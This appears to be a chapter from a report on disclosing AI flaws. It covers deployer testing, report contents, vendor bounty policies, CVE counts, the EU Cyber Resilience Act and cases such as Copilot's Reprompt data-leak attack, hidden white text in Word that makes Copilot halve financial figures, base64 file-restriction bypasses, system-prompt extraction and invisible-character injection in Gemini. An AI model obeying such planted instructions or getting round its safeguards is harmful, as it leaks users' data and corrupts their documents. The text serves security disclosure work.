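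The deployer should start from the outcomes it has forbidden and test the whole product, with the same permissions, connected accounts and safeguards that its users will have. This is necessary even after the developer has tested thoroughly because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in new and more complex ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise recommends testing models and systems separately, and criticizes testers for concentrating on the models.

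Developers can make the deployer's share of the search easier by supplying their attacks along with the results. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents that work together, supports this, arguing that the test procedure carries over to a new deployment but the benchmark numbers do not. The deployer should run the procedure on its own system, and again after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the agents' rules.

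A small shop with no security staff could still do part of this in a few days. It could update its outdated components, list what the assistant must never do, and test whether the developer's attacks can make it do any of those things. If the shop has no time to test a tool, it can leave the tool switched off.

A customer who buys a finished assistant can do less to search for vulnerabilities, so the maker has to do most of the searching that a deployer would otherwise do. For example, nobody outside Microsoft could easily have seen that Copilot's safeguard against images acted too late. The customer can still test what it controls, such as which folders the assistant may read and whether it uses e-mail from strangers.

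## Reporting a flaw and settling who must fix it

Someone who finds a flaw must report it to someone who can fix it. For ordinary software, that is usually the program's maker. For a product built on a general-purpose model, it may be the company that trained the model, the company that built the product, or both. A report that shows only that the model failed gives neither company much to act on.

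### What a report has to contain

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's e-mail assistant follows hidden instructions. She could tell the model's developer that "the model obeys hidden text", but the developer probably knows this already, and it may harm nobody in a plain chat window.

A more useful report would say that on 3 October she sent the assistant an e-mail from an address unknown to the shop. It would name the version of the model the assistant was using and say that the assistant could search orders and send replies. It would also say that in 7 of 20 attempts the assistant replied with the home address of a second customer, whose account she had created for the test, and that nobody at the shop had to approve the reply.

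Knowing the version lets the recipient repeat the test. The list of the assistant's tools shows how a wrong answer became a leak, and the unknown address shows that any outsider could attempt the attack. The effect is that one customer's data reached another person. The failure count shows that the problem recurs, which matters because vendors sometimes reject reports they cannot reproduce.

A developer can seldom fix a flaw knowing only the model's name. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told them that people use Claude, for example, in several versions and modes, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface, or inside other companies' products. The developer therefore also needs to know the version, how the user accessed the model, and the user's location, which determines the applicable law.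 Most of the reporting systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, from the security company Tenable, describes how an instruction in a file's name could influence a coding assistant. It gives the versions of the assistant, code editor and operating system, along with the mode and the model (Claude Sonnet 4). Tenable also warns that the method did not work on every attempt.

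The researcher could help both companies by testing the same e-mail text on the model outside the shop's product. If the model follows the hidden instruction about as often there, the shop's safeguards do little to prevent the failure. If it never does, the cause may be the way the shop combines customers' e-mails with its own instructions, and the developer may have nothing to fix.

A long form can deter people from reporting a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that the number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's form at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Recipients wanted more detail so they could sort reports quickly, while the people filing them wanted less work.

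### Which failures vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner, then looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They also checked for security.txt, a standard website file that lists where to report flaws.

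Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent paid for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8 per cent gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages from those policies and agreed closely, and one then coded the rest.

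The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the failures they named.

| Failure | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
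| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

These rates are based on few policies. The 80 per cent acceptance rate for adversarial examples means four policies out of five, and it excludes the 120 vendors whose policies do not mention AI. Vendors with such policies may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was one of them, and it had repaired a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. Only seven vendors with a reporting channel explicitly refused all AI reports.

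Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when they described it by its effect, such as access to another customer's data, and less willing when they described it by the model's behaviour. This fits the argument that the deployment decides whether a failure is a vulnerability, since the term "jailbreak" does not specify what the attacker gains.

However, not all the reasons vendors gave for exclusion support that argument. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned failures that nobody could reliably reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Two said they could not patch the problem. OpenAI, for instance, argued that model security issues are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

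A flaw can be a vulnerability even when no patch exists, although a lack of impact is a reason to think it is not one. If the shop's assistant gives away customers' addresses, those customers have lost their privacy whether or not anyone knows how to retrain the model. OpenAI's argument may justify handling such reports in a different programme, with other staff and longer deadlines, but not ignoring them. OpenAI did offer a separate channel for AI issues, without rewards.

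Some vendors state the condition explicitly. GitHub excludes reports that show only that outside text influenced its Copilot coding assistant. A prompt injection may qualify for a reward if it gives the attacker greater privileges, exposes data from another repository (a project's store of code), or causes an action without the required confirmation. For the agent that works on a repository by itself, GitHub's stated boundary is that the agent must not reach anything outside that repository and its changes must not skip a required review.

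A researcher can test such a rule, but it gives the user a lot of responsibility. If hidden text leads Copilot to suggest a harmful change and the programmer approves it, GitHub regards the result as her decision. That is fair when the harm is visible in the change, but less so when Copilot suggests installing a package with a plausible name that an attacker has registered, because she could read the suggestion carefully and still miss the problem.

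### AI flaws among the CVE records

If a vendor accepts a report, the flaw may receive a CVE identifier. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 to see how many concerned AI. A system of several language-model agents, in which one part proposed a classification and another criticised it, sorted the records into three classes: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI". It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of attacks on machine learning.

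Roughly 2,000 of the records, or about 1.57 per cent, were relevant to AI. About 1,340 of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the supply chain, and about 670 concerned adversarial AI. Records involving adversarial AI had become more common since 2024, but some types of attack on NIST's list were still underrepresented.

When a class is this rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. If a classifier wrongly put 0.5 per cent of the other records in the adversarial class, it would add about 640 false entries, nearly as many as Maugeri found in total. The 0.5 per cent figure is illustrative, not his system's measured error rate. Using one language model to check another may remove careless mistakes, but both may misread a vague description in the same way.

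CVE descriptions are often short, and Maugeri recommends adding the full text of advisories and related weakness entries. A reader may learn from a record that an attacker can run commands in a chatbot product, but not whether the attack goes through the model or an ordinary web form. No classifier could reliably sort such a record from its text alone.

The count also leaves out flaws that never received an identifier. A vendor may have rejected the report, quietly fixed its own service, or had no address for receiving reports. So the low share of adversarial records doesn't show that attacks on models are rare.

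The CVE programme has been working on guidance about which AI flaws should get identifiers. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a document to clarify the programme's position, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook covers prompt injection and flaws in *deserialisation*, the step in which a program loads a saved model. A deserialisation flaw can let a malicious model file run code on the computer that opens it.

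The working group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This resembles NVIDIA's position, and Maugeri's figures give the claim limited support. Two thirds of the AI-related records he found concern traditional vulnerabilities, but the CVE programme normally assigns identifiers to products, so it would produce many such records even if models had just as many flaws as applications.

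The playbook was still a draft in October 2025, and the Board had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Members asked for precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They also supported publishing case studies. These might help more than another definition, because people who agree on a rule's wording can still disagree about how it applies to a particular assistant.

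At the same meeting, the Board discussed permanently disputed records. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to show both views in the record and let its users respond as their circumstances require. The second approach suits flaws whose importance varies with the deployment, but it helps only users who know enough about their own systems to choose.

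### The dispute over four Copilot findings

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly disagreed with Microsoft over four findings in Copilot. The security company TecnetOne describes them. Direct and indirect prompt injections could each expose the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that Microsoft gives the model. A user could get past a restriction on file types by encoding a forbidden file as base64 text and having Copilot rebuild it. A user could also run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

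Microsoft closed the cases, stating that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), relaying a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer, gives Microsoft's general reasons for calling a finding out of scope. For example, the finding may cross no security boundary, affect only the finder's own environment, or reveal information that is not sensitive enough.

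These reasons match the published terms of Microsoft's Copilot bounty, which exclude leaked system prompts and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Since February 2025, Microsoft has judged severity in the bounty by its classification for online services as well as its classification for AI, as announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025).

Microsoft draws a security boundary between what one person may access and what belongs to someone else. Russell and those who agreed with him also objected when users could bypass limits Microsoft had set on the product. If Copilot refuses a type of file and a user gets one in anyway, the user has bypassed a control even if nobody else is harmed.

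The CERT/CC definition gives Russell some support, because a ban on certain files looks like a security policy, and he found a way to violate it. Whether the ban is a security policy depends on its purpose. If Microsoft bans the files to keep malicious programs out of storage that colleagues share, getting past the ban endangers those colleagues. If Microsoft bans them only because Copilot handles those formats badly, a user who gets past the ban gains nothing that Microsoft needed to deny her. Microsoft could settle much of the argument by stating the ban's purpose.

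TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does not consider a leaked system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger arises if the prompt contains secrets or if the product relies on it to enforce permissions. An attacker can often infer the rules from the model's answers, even without seeing the prompt. The Linux environment is meant to contain whatever runs inside it, so the important test is whether a command can reach the host computer or another user's files.

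Russell also pointed out that Anthropic's Claude refused inputs that Copilot accepted. This suggests that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour harmed anyone. Some of his critics replied that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but this limitation only makes the flaw hard to repair.

In the same month, another attack on Copilot did let one person get at another's data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how clicking a genuine Microsoft link started a Copilot conversation with a prompt the attacker had written. Safeguards against leaking data applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, which the attacker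 could use to ask about the victim's files, home or holiday plans. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which affected the consumer version of Copilot.

Reprompt and Russell's prompt injections both exploit the model's inability to tell whose instructions it is reading. Microsoft treated them differently because of whose data the attacker could reach, and its criterion seems right on that point.

### Invisible text in Gemini

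Google's refusal in 2025 to treat invisible text in Gemini as a security bug is harder to defend. The security company FireTail had reported that an attacker could hide instructions in text such as an e-mail or a calendar invitation, using special characters that the screen does not display but the model still reads. Google considered this a form of *social engineering*, which means deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system.

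Google has a better argument against accepting jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues quote it as saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument doesn't apply to an invitation from a stranger, because the stranger chooses the text and somebody else receives the answer. The recipient also can't be expected to spot a deception in characters she cannot see.

Whether hidden text exposes a vulnerability still depends on its effect. If the text only makes Gemini's summary long-winded, Google may reasonably call it a quality defect. But if it changes who appears to have organised a meeting, so that the user sends documents to the wrong person, the attacker has gained influence over the user that an ordinary invitation would not have given him. Microsoft fixed a flaw that allowed similar false messages in Copilot's e-mail summaries, although those messages could also contain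 links that leaked data.

Hidden characters were already a known problem. Piao and colleagues mention earlier research by Boucher and others, who told companies that a single imperceptible character could disrupt their commercial language-processing models. Boucher's group received little response, and most providers did not fix their models at the time.

### When each side leaves the fix to the other

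If the context of use decides whether a failure is a vulnerability, the model's developer can blame the shop's application and the shop can reply that it did not train the model, but neither answer helps the customer whose address leaked.

A researcher could follow all of the published rules below and still find nobody who accepts her report, though each rule may be sensible by itself. NVIDIA assigns most failures to the application. In its bounty terms, Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's position was that it could not fix such flaws directly. GitHub refers some flaws in its Copilot editor features to Microsoft, which maintains those features, and leaves it to the programmer to approve suggested code.

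An unresolved flaw in Copilot for Word shows how hard the division can be. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document in small white text. When Copilot used the document to draft a report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. A colleague who later used that file as a source would get wrong figures too, even without the original document.

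Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, blocked the original wording, and then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said a reworded version worked the next day on GPT-5.6, and that the attack still worked when he published it on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. The Hacker News found no CVE identifier or separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw, and Måløy reported no real attacks in his disclosure.

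The model's developer can still help with the repair, even though replacing the model did not remove the failure. A model that follows hidden instructions less often would protect Word and many other products. Microsoft controls what Word sends to the model. According to Måløy, Word first strips out the colour and size of the text, so the model cannot tell which text a person would not see. Word could leave out white text, but an attacker might then write the instruction in ordinary type on page 40 of a long appendix.

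Måløy recommends that customers check outside documents before using them and compare the figures in a draft with their sources, but believes customers can't fully solve the problem. Choosing the documents therefore doesn't make customers responsible for the flaw.

The context argument is about whether a failure endangers anyone in a particular product. If it does, the product's maker should contain the damage, because it can usually do so soonest, and the two companies need not pass the problem back and forth. The shop could stop its assistant from sending e-mails the same afternoon, while retraining a model might take months and still not work.

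The shop should also pass the report on to the model's developer. The developer should then find out whether the failure affects other customers, tell them about it, and make the failure rarer if it can. It should not wait for every shop to prove a separate leak. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies that build on another company's model forward relevant reports, or name the model they use and direct researchers to its developer.

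Shared responsibility can become an excuse for inaction if nobody has a specific task. The shop's contract with the developer could state who must acknowledge a report, who must tell customers and how soon. The shop's deadline for restricting its assistant should not depend on when the developer finishes investigating.

### Reports about more than security

Some failures do harm without violating any policy a security team would recognise. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 recorded incidents and found that 41 per cent of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5 per cent of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerability reports. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy failures, but the gap between the two figures is large.

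Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, partly to deal with this. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and MITRE. Their term *flaw* extends CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability to cover policies on safety and other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could therefore have a reportable flaw even if no attacker is involved.

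A person using FLARE-AI first classifies the problem, and her answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. She can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, which saves work when one attack succeeds against many companies' models. With the separate forms used by the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues studied, she would have had to report the attack to each company. Only 8 of those systems shared or coordinated reports with other organisations.

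Sending a report to both the shop and the developer makes it harder for either to claim that it never knew about the flaw. But it doesn't settle which of them must fix it, and each may assume that the other has started. It could also add to the many reports that security teams already handle. Each copy would be more useful if it named the other recipients and whoever had agreed to lead the repair.

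### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this responsibility a legal duty for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices such as the face lock.

Under the Act, an *exploitable vulnerability* is one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". The lock's flaw meets this definition if the patterned glasses open it at an ordinary front door, even if no burglar has tried them, but not if they work only under laboratory lighting. From December 2027, manufacturers must not put products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market.

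The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply in fewer cases. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. The time limit for reporting therefore starts when the manufacturer learns that a burglar has used the glasses to open a lock, but not when a researcher uses them to open her own.

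The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning to the responsible national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar early deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

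Another duty, which applies from December 2027, is relevant when each side is waiting for the other to act. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and also deal with it in its own product. If the lock contains a classifier bought from another company, the lock's maker therefore cannot meet this duty just by forwarding the researcher's e-mail.

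An assistant that a company offers only through a website generally falls outside the Act, unless it supports a product that the Act covers. The duty about components is less clear when a product sends requests to a model on another company's servers, since the manufacturer may never receive a copy of the model and may not know when it changes.
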